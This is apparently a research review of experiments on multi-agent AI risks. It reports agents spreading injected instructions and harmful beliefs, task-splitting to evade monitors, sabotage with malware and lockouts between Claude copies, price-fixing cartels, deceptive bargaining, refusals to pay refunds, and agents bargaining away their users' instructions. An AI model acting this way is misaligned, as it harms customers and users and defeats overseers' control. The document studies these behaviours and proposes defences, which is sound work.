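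An AI agent may sometimes get another to take a harmful action just by asking. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) describes a test designed to isolate the effect of trust between agents. A peer agent asked models with access to a computer's command line to run a malicious command, and every model tested did so without a jailbreak. The system kept answering the user's questions correctly, so the user would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The test measured how many models ran the command at a peer's request, not how often repeated attempts would succeed under varying conditions.

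*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) had models play a game in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another. Most sent more to a player described as human than to one described as an AI. The models, which included GPT-4, are now obsolete. The game also tested trust in strangers, and a model that distrusts AI systems in general could still do what another AI agent asks when they work together.

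### Informants that lie

An AI can also mislead others without asking them to do anything improper. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tests how well Claude models notice that an informant is lying. A model makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't observe. It relies on four scouts whose reports partly overlap. The scouts follow a script, and one of them lies at a fixed rate about facts that affect the decisions. Nobody warns the model that a scout might be unreliable.

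The overlap between the scouts' reports makes it possible to find the liar. Suppose one scout reports that the northern road is clear and another reports that it's blocked. One of them must be wrong, but these two reports don't show which. If a third scout later contradicts the first about a different road, the first is most likely to be the liar. Anthropic compared the models with a simple rule that gives every scout's reports equal weight and with another that discards a scout's reports once two other scouts have contradicted it.

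Accuracy fell as the single dishonest source lied more often. Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models, which are smaller, fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the performance of a listener that always identifies the liar.

The liar in this test was fairly easy to deal with, because it didn't change its behaviour in response to the model and had no accomplice. All the listeners were Claude models. Mythos 5's result shows only how it performed against a simple liar, and a capable AI that set out to deceive others would probably be harder to catch.

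Models can't solve the problem by distrusting everyone either. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also had private facts that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, but groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. The agents either failed to share what only they knew or gave too little weight to a lone dissenter. Making them more sceptical of lone dissenters might protect them from some liars, but it would make this failure worse.

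Looking for contradictions also doesn't help much when the lie is about authority. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes experiments in which agents arrange meetings for a professor and two teaching assistants. An instructor's agent may be entitled to announce a new deadline while an assistant's agent is not, yet their messages would look identical. To tell them apart, an agent needs to know who is allowed to decide what in that workplace. The paper concludes that better models alone are probably not enough, since more intelligence doesn't supply that information.

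### Instructions and ideas that spread

An AI trying to influence many others would have much less work to do if its message spread on its own. Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave an early demonstration of this with language models, introducing "prompt infection", in which a prompt injection makes the agent that reads it pass the same instructions to other agents, much as a computer virus copies itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* raises the possibility that infected agents might also alter the instructions as they pass them on, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection.

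*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the Agent Smith experiment, in which a manipulated image in one agent's memory spread through a simulated population as agents interacted in pairs. In another experiment, harmless-looking instructions caused agents to keep sending each other useless messages until they could no longer work together. A study of malicious instructions that travelled over several steps found that measures to slow their spread could also make agents worse at cooperating.

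In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied agents that spread an idea by persuading each other of it. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared software project. The researchers gave one of them a belief to promote and let it contact the others only through direct messages. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. An automated search had refined the wording of the beliefs over many rounds to help them spread. At the end, a judge read each agent's memory file, and the researchers counted an agent as infected only if the file clearly advocated the belief.

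Harmless beliefs spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief in AI supremacy took hold among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some of the Gemini agents abandoned their project and wrote programs to spread the belief further. Seriously harmful actions were rare, and an agent went as far as sending commands to the network around it in only one of 20 trials. The belief spread poorly when the first agent could reach only one other, which had to pass it on to the rest.

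A second experiment tested longer chains. An infected agent exchanged messages with a new one, and the researchers then wiped the conversation, leaving only what the agents had saved to files. If an infected agent converts a share *p* of those it meets, the idea tends to spread exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/*p* others. The success rate depended heavily on where the infected agent had saved the idea. When it was in a file that the agent reads as its standing instructions at the start of every session, 55% of its attempts to convert others succeeded, so two meetings would be enough for exponential spread. When it was in an ordinary file, which agents often overlooked in their next session, only 17% succeeded and it would take six meetings. Preventing agents from rewriting their standing instructions might therefore slow such spread considerably.

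Beliefs often changed as they spread. One advocating AI rights lost its political content and became a vague commitment to take other minds seriously. Instructions to take a specific action lasted better. The researchers tested four, from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files, and all of them spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Haiku had rejected a belief in AI supremacy, so a model that rejects a harmful belief may still pass on a harmful instruction. However, repeated attempts to get Haiku agents to spread an instruction to steal secrets all failed.

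A short warning about self-spreading ideas gave agents almost complete protection, even when the researchers searched for new wording to defeat it. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the idea from its instructions. This supports the argument that recruiting is risky because a potential helper may turn against the recruiter. The warning's effectiveness also fits Anthropic's observation that its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own motives, but don't act on this unless prompted. The warning may work by reminding agents to use what they already know.

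Ordinary working conditions also offer some protection. Agents with their own task often forgot to pass the idea on, and agents that believed they were on a social network were more suspicious of messages. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but their method failed to produce an idea that spread well through posts alone. They achieved moderate spread among Gemini agents only by combining persuasion with conventional malware. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts but no evidence of very successful spread. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, and that developers can defend against it fairly easily. Larger networks could change this by giving ideas more opportunities to adapt.

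Subliminal prompting may be a harder route to block. It uses text to bias a model towards a concept that has no apparent connection with the text's meaning. For instance, text that never mentions a particular animal might make a model more likely to name that animal as its favourite. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) biased one agent in this way and measured the effect across six agents, connected in two different patterns. The bias weakened as it spread but persisted throughout the network.

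A filter that searches messages for suspicious content would find little to flag in such text, and a warned agent would have no obvious idea to reject. But a slight bias towards a concept is very different from an instruction to break into a server. An attacker would need this route to carry something specific enough to be useful, and to stay strong enough after several steps to change what agents do.

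### Whether newer models resist better

Newer models are often harder to subvert or deceive, but not always. The clearest improvement is in Anthropic's test with the lying scout, although it covers only one company's models. In BAD-ACTS, attacks on teams running on Qwen3 succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 71% for the older Qwen2.5. On the travel team, however, attacks succeeded more often against Qwen3 (95%) than against Qwen2.5 (76%).

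In the chain experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune to the action instructions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant unless its standing instructions were blank. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, even though both had rejected AI supremacy in the software project. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that capability alone doesn't predict resistance well. So a company that uses agents from several developers can't assume they will all resist just because one does.

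The jailbreak results are the most dated, since the targets were models from 2024 and 2025. Claude 4 Sonnet's two failures in 70 show that much stronger resistance was already possible then. Some of its contemporaries may have had low resistance more because of their developers' priorities than their developers' abilities. If so, newer models wouldn't be more resistant just because they are newer.

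### What agents did beyond their orders

The attackers sometimes did less than their instructions asked. Hagendorff and colleagues found that their attackers needed more detailed guidance than a brief order to jailbreak the target. DeepSeek-R1 often stopped after succeeding, sometimes because it recognised what it had done and refused to continue. In the chain experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread harmful instructions even when they were in its own standing instructions, and warned the other agent about them. An AI trying to use these models would have to overcome some reluctance to attack other models as well as to do harm directly.

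In the software project, agents that had started out uninfected began to discuss converting or "purging" colleagues that hadn't adopted the harmful belief, though the researchers hadn't explicitly told them to. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw this often, both between the first infected agent and its recruits and among the recruits themselves. This is weak evidence of initiative, because the researchers had designed the original belief to spread and to win agents over. Anthropic's experiments on conflicting tasks and on prices are more informative, because agents sabotaged each other or colluded without being assigned the role of attacker.

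## Experiments on delegation inside teams of AI agents

Subagents are set up to follow an orchestrator's instructions, so it doesn't need to jailbreak or deceive them to make them work. If the orchestrator adopted a harmful goal, it could split up the work, assign the parts and pass on the access each part required, as it would for any other project.

Suppose an online shop tells an orchestrator to reduce the cost of refunds. The orchestrator has one subagent predict which customers would give up after a first rejection, another write a polite rejection letter, and a third make the refund system reject every customer on a list. Each job looks like routine office work, but together they cheat the customers least likely to complain, many of whom turn out to be old or ill.

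The subagent that changes the refund system needs access to it. The easiest way for the orchestrator to grant access is to share its own login, which may also open the customer records and the shop's bank account. If that subagent delegates part of its job, it can share the login again. When a customer complains, an investigator will find that the three agents followed reasonable instructions and that the owner only asked for lower costs.

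*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, gives three reasons why blame can be hard to assign in such a chain. The records may be incomplete. They may be complete but too tangled to show which step was decisive. Or there may have been no decisive step, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Better record-keeping can help with the first two problems but not the third.

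### Splitting a task between models

In early experiments on splitting harmful tasks, researchers devised the plan themselves. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together wrote working code with a deliberate security flaw in 43% of attempts, while neither managed more than about 3% alone. Claude was skilled enough but refused, and Llama usually tried but lacked the skill. Splitting the task and giving every part to Llama hardly helped, so the gain came from combining models with different strengths.

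This is evidence of added harm. It also shows a kind of compliance that better refusals wouldn't prevent, because Claude never received a harmful request. Both models are long obsolete, but an orchestrator could still combine different models' strengths in this way. Companies save money by having capable orchestrators pass work to cheaper models, so an orchestrator that would refuse to do something itself may have access to a model that is less likely to refuse.

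Attackers have since used task-splitting in practice. The hacking group GTG-1002, for example, divided an espionage campaign among Claude subagents. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors miss such attacks when they check each agent's activity separately, and as far as he knows, all current monitoring works that way. Anthropic's Claude Fable has stricter filters that try to block every request in the most dangerous fields. These filters might stop a harmless-looking part of a plan to build a weapon, but they would not block a request about refund statistics, and Anderson thinks other fields may remain exposed.

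### Teams that behave worse than one agent

A team can also cause harm when nobody is trying to get around its safeguards. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents to a single agent running on the same model, on 12 tasks in which a business could do better by behaving badly.

Ten of the tasks, based on large enforcement actions by ten American federal agencies, asked an AI consultancy for a business proposal. In one, a regional bank wants to increase its market share and profits. Regulators said the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued the same aim through discriminatory lending. The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns were all agents, which emailed each other until one of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent had to simulate a discussion among the same roles before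 writing its own proposal, so role-playing alone was less likely to explain any difference between it and the team.

The other two tasks were for software teams. One was to build a system that recommends 50 news articles to get as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more readers. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them. For these tasks, Shen and colleagues measured ethics by the share of false articles recommended and the share of sepsis cases missed. For the consultancy, AI graders scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on its business value and on its adherence to principles adapted from Claude's constitution.

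On average, the teams did better at business and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent's ethics score was 2.92 points higher than the team's on the seven-point scale. This was partly because the single agent refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues left out all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. On a request to increase sales of painkillers, for example, the single agent scored 5.16 and the team 3.42. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from a team also found a gap, although their scores agreed only moderately with the AI graders' scores.

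Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the division of labour, since agents that worked on a narrow part of the problem lost sight of ethical limits on the whole problem. How the teams handled refusals also mattered. When some agents declined to take part, the others stopped emailing them and continued with the willing ones, so the agent that wrote the final proposal was less likely to refuse. A team can work around an agent that refuses unless that agent also alerts a human.

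The study is good evidence that a team can add harm, because it compares the team directly with a single agent. On the software tasks, the researchers even gave the single agent extra rounds of work. The study is weaker evidence that agents would do harm on their own initiative. Nobody asked for unethical proposals, but the teams were pursuing a goal that a human had set, and no agent seems to have deliberately used the others to do harm. Part of the added harm may arise because teams pursue their assigned goal more thoroughly, and the researchers had chosen goals that conflicted with ethics. Even so, the added harm could matter to a company that gives its agents such a goal.

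All five models in the study date from 2025, and Shen and colleagues don't claim that every model shows the gap. The consultancy produced only written advice, which a human client could still reject. But adding a simple review step did not close the gap.

### Collusion within a cooperative team

The agents in those teams were all working towards the same goal. A few members might instead work together to benefit themselves, even if they harm the team. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with simple cooperative problems, such as assigning software jobs or transferring patients between hospitals. Each agent makes a choice, and the team's score depends on how the choices fit together. Because the researchers know the score for every combination, they can calculate how much a subgroup's choices lower the team's score.

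The paper defines collusion as coordination by a subgroup that lowers the team's score by at least a set amount compared with normal operation. It describes how far an agent has strayed by treating the agent as if it valued each outcome at (1 − λ) times the team's score plus λ times the outcome's score on the subgroup's hidden aim. λ ranges from 0, for an agent loyal to the team, to 1, for an agent that ignores the team's score.

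Even a modest λ can change what an agent does. Suppose one option is worth 10 to the team and nothing to the subgroup, while another is worth 7 to the team and 8 to the subgroup. With λ = 0.2, the agent values the options at 8 and 7.2, so it chooses the first. With λ = 0.3, it values them at 7 and 7.3, so it chooses the second and colludes with the subgroup.

In the main test, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel that the rest of the team couldn't read, but didn't instruct them to collude. Most of the 19 models tested showed some tendency to do so anyway, which the researchers call unprompted collusion. The behaviour could be quite mild, which weakens it as evidence of initiative. In one example, an agent tells the other which poster job it wants and suggests that they avoid duplicating each other's work, as colleagues often do. When the researchers prompted two agents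 to pursue an aim of their own, the messages were more obviously improper, with one agent planning to prank a teacher and leave the heavy work to others.

The private channel may also have suggested to the agents that they had something to keep secret from the others. The test shows what agents do with such a channel, but not whether they would create one themselves, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

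Agents often planned to collude and then chose actions that didn't serve the plan. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". The agents may have coordinated badly, or the problem may have offered no good way to cheat. Monitoring only the agents' messages would raise false alarms and miss agents that colluded through their actions without discussing it. Monitoring both messages and actions is easier in a small problem with known scores than in an office where nobody knows what the best outcome would have been.

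### Whether a team can do more

Even a team that is as scrupulous as a single agent could do more harm if it were more capable. Anthropic compared a team of agents with independent agents at finding security flaws in software, which both attackers and defenders do. It gave 45 agents running on Mythos Preview a virtual machine each, a shared forum, and the same instruction to search 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and genuine. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Independent agents, each directed to a particular section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

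The team found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three. But the independent agents had to keep to the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Counting only flaws in the core code, the team found about five per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate.

The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so the team missed nine that the independent agents found. The team's agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that this sort of coordination will eventually outperform separate searches. The test doesn't show how much coordination helped, though, because the team was also free to choose where to look. A fairer comparison would give 45 independent agents the same freedom but no forum. The choice of model probably also mattered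 a great deal, since a similar team running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

Searching for flaws is easier for a team than building something together, because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. In some groups it assigned roles such as art direction and testing, and in others it named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. Neither arrangement made much difference, and all the games were bad. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have obeyed a harmful order from their chief executive.

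Newer models did coordinate better in some ways. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the game's code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Copies of one model also tend to produce the same ideas, which makes each extra copy less useful. In an early version of the test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name.

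Adding agents to a team seems mostly to make it faster. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, performance in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 improved most between one agent and ten. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty when all had two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. The researcher Toby Ord estimates that the speed of a GPT-5.6 Sol swarm rises with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A hundred agents would then work between 10 and 25 times as fast as one, at 100 times the cost per hour.

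By contrast, in a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, teams of agents scored higher on certain tests than single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and only a team completed one task. According to the newsletter, this may not hold beyond a few examples. Even if it doesn't, speed may matter as much as ability in an attack that has to finish before the defenders respond.

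### How laboratories train agents to work together

Until recently, AI agents worked together rather poorly. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, said in a podcast interview that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Understanding AI reports from his interviews that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging each other and encourages them to work together toward objectives.

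Brown called this kind of behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". He attributes OpenAI's eventual success mainly to the models becoming more general and powerful, and hasn't explained what else changed. OpenAI used 10,000 agents in its September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, but Brown gave less than a tenth of the credit to using many agents. He said 1,000 might have done nearly as well.

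Laboratories also train agents to work under an orchestrator. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this subagent training played an important part in making its agents defer to one another during the attack on Hugging Face. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a model high scores on its tasks. A subagent that stops to question its orchestrator will usually get less done, so training would tend to favour subagents that follow instructions without question. The habit might then extend to following any agent that sounds as if it knows what the group is doing.

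Agents may also have learned from ordinary training on difficult tasks that cooperating with others helps them get high scores. Anderson would find this more worrying, presumably because laboratories couldn't remove the behaviour just by changing how they train subagents. Another possible cause of the deference is training models to be agreeable to users. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the Gradient Institute argues that such training inclines models to join an apparent consensus, and that models rarely learn to question the authority behind an instruction. A message from another agent could trigger the same response as a message from a user.

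Some apparent deference may have other causes. Copies of one model in the same situation often make the same choice independently, as the 18 agents with identical branch names did. The agents that joined the attack were probably already looking for a way to cheat, so their peers' example may only have given them an excuse.

OpenAI knows how it trained its agents, so its view deserves some weight, but Anderson cites no experiment that separates these explanations. He notes that Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, though less seriously. He thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, and that confirming this would help show how readily the behaviour emerges from different kinds of training. A more direct test would compare the same model before and after subagent training, and count how often it abandons its own task for one that a group of agents proposes.

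Changing the training could introduce other problems. If a laboratory rewarded each agent for its own contribution, agents might learn to claim credit for others' work or hide their own so that nobody could copy it. If the laboratory limited how much text agents could exchange, they might develop a shorthand that people can't read. Either would make it harder to work out which agent did what.

### Permissions and accountability

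For each kind of failure, the Gradient Institute lists possible precautions and leaves the organisation to choose among them by weighing the risk against the cost. Its discussion of delegation centres on what security specialists call the confused deputy. In this failure, an agent that lacks permission to do something asks an agent that has permission to do it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate.

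To prevent this, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests narrowing permissions each time an agent delegates. In the refund example, the subagent would get permission to edit one list for an hour instead of the shop's main login. It would also have to check immediately before every sensitive action that the owner still authorised it, because the owner might withdraw permission while the work is under way. Shutting down an orchestrator should shut down its subagents too. Limits on the number of subagents and how long they can run would contain any that kept running.

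The Gradient Institute suggests giving every running instance its own identity and linking it to a named person. Logs should record what each agent did, what it passed on and what information it had at the time. Organisations should also decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong, which would help most when no single step caused the harm. The shop's refund manager would have to answer for how customers were treated even if nobody could say which agent was at fault. Managers can also plant known errors among the requests sent to human reviewers for approval and measure how many the reviewers catch.

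The Gradient Institute's suggestions on permissions rest mostly on guidance and proposals. It cites a paper by South and colleagues on digital identities for agents to support narrowing permissions, and a list of security risks from OWASP, a software security organisation, to support repeated checks. For shutting down subagents, it cites practices proposed by Shavit and colleagues. None of the three sources is an experiment that measures how many harmful delegations the precaution would stop.

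Some suggestions about errors and teamwork have more experimental support. Barrak studied a team with a planner, an agent that carried out the plan and a critic. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the mistakes they received. The Gradient Institute uses these findings to argue that agents should hand over work in standard forms, so that software can check for missing or invalid information. It also recommends using different models within a team, citing a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. But that study found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, so using different models may provide less independent checking than expected.

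The BAD-ACTS experiments probably come closest to testing the advice on permissions. Restricting each tool to particular agents often failed there, because corrupt agents got other agents that had the right tools to act for them. Narrow permissions therefore offer much less protection if agents with broader permissions act for others without checking.

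## Experiments on competition and control of shared resources

Agents in a team usually share a goal, but agents that work for different people may have conflicting goals and still need the same server, queue or market. In 2026, several experiments gave AI models ordinary tasks in such situations without ordering them to attack, deceive or collude. The results are therefore mainly evidence about whether models do these things on their own initiative.

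### Three copies with conflicting tasks

Anthropic based one test on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three instances of the same Claude model each had to translate a program into a different programming language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. Each instance had its own virtual machine and started with no information about the others, but the program was on a fourth machine that all three could access. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs per model.

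The agents got in each other's way, and instances of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They responded with increasingly aggressive sabotage. Agents disabled each other's user accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed the others' processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic describes some of it as self-replicating malware. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent planned to pass off its process-killing script as a system health monitor.

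A Mythos Preview agent noticed that it could lock out the other two agents by revoking their administrator rights. It considered that real people might suffer, calling the move very aggressive and "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but still treated it as an option, weighing it against an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable.

Many runs ended with a lockout, which Anthropic counts as settlement by force. It counts a run as settled by passivity if all but one of the agents gave up, and by truce if they all agreed on a way to end the conflict. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents typically reached a truce after realising that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They removed their malicious code, apologised to each other in notes and asked a human to step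 in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity, while it had "behaved badly".

Anthropic suspects that the difference depends partly on whether a model considers what the others want and how they will react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. Despite the 98% figure, Mythos 5 agents were not always peaceful from the start. In some runs, one of them locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic observes that more capable models can act forcefully more quickly, so on a company's live server they might do considerable damage before reconsidering.

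The researchers designed the conflict, but something similar could easily happen by accident if three managers at one company gave contradictory instructions. Anderson expects that as training makes agents more persistent in finishing their tasks, subtle mistakes could cause surprising conflicts even among agents that are meant to cooperate.

The experiment is also relevant to the worry that copies of one model will side with each other against people. These agents were copies, but they fought because their instructions conflicted, so a shared origin evidently isn't enough to unite them. However, the Mythos 5 agents' readiness to make peace suggests that such fighting may not last long.

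### An agreement at the users' expense

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled on a language by comparing how well the program performed in each one, and the losers gave way. In one run, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but would probably favour Rust. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully and abandoned what their users had asked for.

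A contest does less damage than sabotage, and the agents couldn't fulfill all three requests. But the losing agents had no authority to bargain away their users' instructions, and they could have asked a person to decide, as agents in other runs did. The Rust agent got the losing agents to act against their users' wishes just by proposing something that sounded fair. The harm was slight because the users still had a working program. The same method could do more damage if the agents were dividing a budget or deciding whose data to delete.

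Anthropic counts a run as a truce if all the agents accept a settlement, so the 98% truce rate for Mythos 5 may include runs in which two of the three users lost out and nobody consulted them.

### A flooded queue

Agents can also ruin a shared resource without trying to harm each other. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system that could handle only a limited number, with no other way to coordinate. They quickly wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

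An agent that sends requests more often than the others gets ahead of them. If they all do it, none gains an advantage and the requests clog the system. People make the same mistake, but copies of one model are especially prone to it because they tend to act alike. Anthropic also saw this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if they all cooperate. The agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

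No agent used another here. Anthropic doesn't report that any agent took control of the queue and made the others ask for places, which would have been much closer to using them. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly, because they will have different backgrounds and come from different companies.

One remedy it suggests is a shared forum where agents can agree on rules. An agreement about a queue would help everyone, but an agreement among sellers in a market might hurt customers.

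### Sellers that agree on prices

Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell in the same market. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, if the products are identical and buyers choose the cheapest, sellers will undercut each other until the price is barely above cost, which economists call Bertrand competition. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

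Suppose three sellers each pay $1.50 per bottle for a drink. Every day, 300 customers each buy one bottle from the cheapest seller, or split evenly among the sellers if the prices are equal.

| Situation | Price paid | Daily profit per seller | Customers' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price war | $1.55 | $5 | $465 |
| Agreed minimum price | $2.15 | $65 | $645 |
| One seller undercuts the agreement | $2.14 | $192 for that seller, nothing for the others | $642 |

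The agreement moves $180 a day from the customers to the sellers. In a real market, the higher price would also stop some people from buying a drink, and no seller gains what they lose. But each seller can nearly triple its profit by charging a cent less than the agreed price, so such agreements often break down unless members can detect and punish cheating.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication between the agents, but they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of what everyone was charging. Preventing collusion by controlling what agents can say to each other may therefore be hard. But matching prices isn't always collusion, since two honest petrol stations on the same road may well charge the same. The test is whether the price stays well above cost. Anthropic regards the behaviour as collusion but doesn't report how high the matched prices were.

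### Vending-Bench Arena

A longer contest gave agents more ways to exploit each other. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and bargains with suppliers, some of which try to cheat it. According to TechFeed, each model starts with $500, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model is scored only on its final bank balance. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. In the multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

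Anderson notes that, apart from some basic capability tests for Opus 5, the Arena is the only multi-agent test in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. System cards therefore depend heavily on the Arena for evidence of how models treat their rivals.

Claude World reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, organised a price-fixing cartel on its own and recruited all three of its competitors. It also sold stock to a rival that had run short, at mark-ups of 22% to 75%. According to Futurism, it directed rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying that the model was "highly motivated to win" and took concerning actions more often than earlier models.

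It also cheated suppliers and customers. It got a 40% discount from one supplier by claiming to order more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it was also buying from competitors. In its end-of-year review, it listed not paying refunds among its successes because this had saved hundreds of dollars.

In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks for $1.50, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

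Sol's profit from cheating depended on its rivals keeping their prices high. In the example above, a seller that undercuts its rivals by one cent makes $192 a day if they charge $2.15, but only $12 if they charge $1.55. Sol persuaded the other agents to adopt the prices that made cheating profitable, so it was using them in a fairly full sense, although it never gave them an order.

TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) ranks Opus 5 first with $11,182, its average when it ran the business without rivals. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. A model with a good general record on deception can apparently still collude with its competitors.

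### Rivals more than tools

The Arena models mostly competed or colluded with each other and hardly ever directed another agent's work. A cartel member is closer to a partner than a tool, because it shares the profits and can leave. But some models tried to stop others from leaving. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed price. It warned one rival that it and another seller had "far deeper reserves" and could hold out longer.

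Other models tried to control supplies that their rivals needed. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a plan by Claude Fable 5 to become a competitor's wholesaler, make the competitor dependent and then dictate its prices, in a relationship "where I control the supply chain". Andon Labs had earlier found Claude models using their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. A human had asked these models only to make money, and they came up with the idea of controlling another AI to do it.

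This kind of control has limits, since a rival with other suppliers can buy elsewhere, and even a rival that gives in still runs the rest of its business. An agent that controlled something with no substitute, such as the computing time that all the other agents run on, would be more worrying.

The instructions weaken the evidence that the models acted on their own initiative. A model that is told to do "whatever it takes" and is scored only on its bank balance might conclude that the designers expect ruthlessness. The Arena also lets competitors email each other from the start, so the models didn't have to find a secret way to communicate. A fairer test would tell the model to obey the law, or give it an ordinary job in which rivals happen to be present, as in Anthropic's programming test.

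Many of the models also seem to have known that they were in a simulation. Andon Labs points out that a model can rationalise fixing prices on the grounds that no real people are affected. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Opus 4.8 could tell real deployment data from artificial copies 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. Knowing that a test is simulated could distort its results, because a model might misbehave if it thinks nobody will suffer, or behave well if it thinks someone is grading it.

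Fable 5's awareness that it was in a simulation doesn't fully explain its behaviour. Early in one run, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, it considered proposing a price agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization". Andon Labs found that Fable 5 made such excuses more than any other model it had tested.

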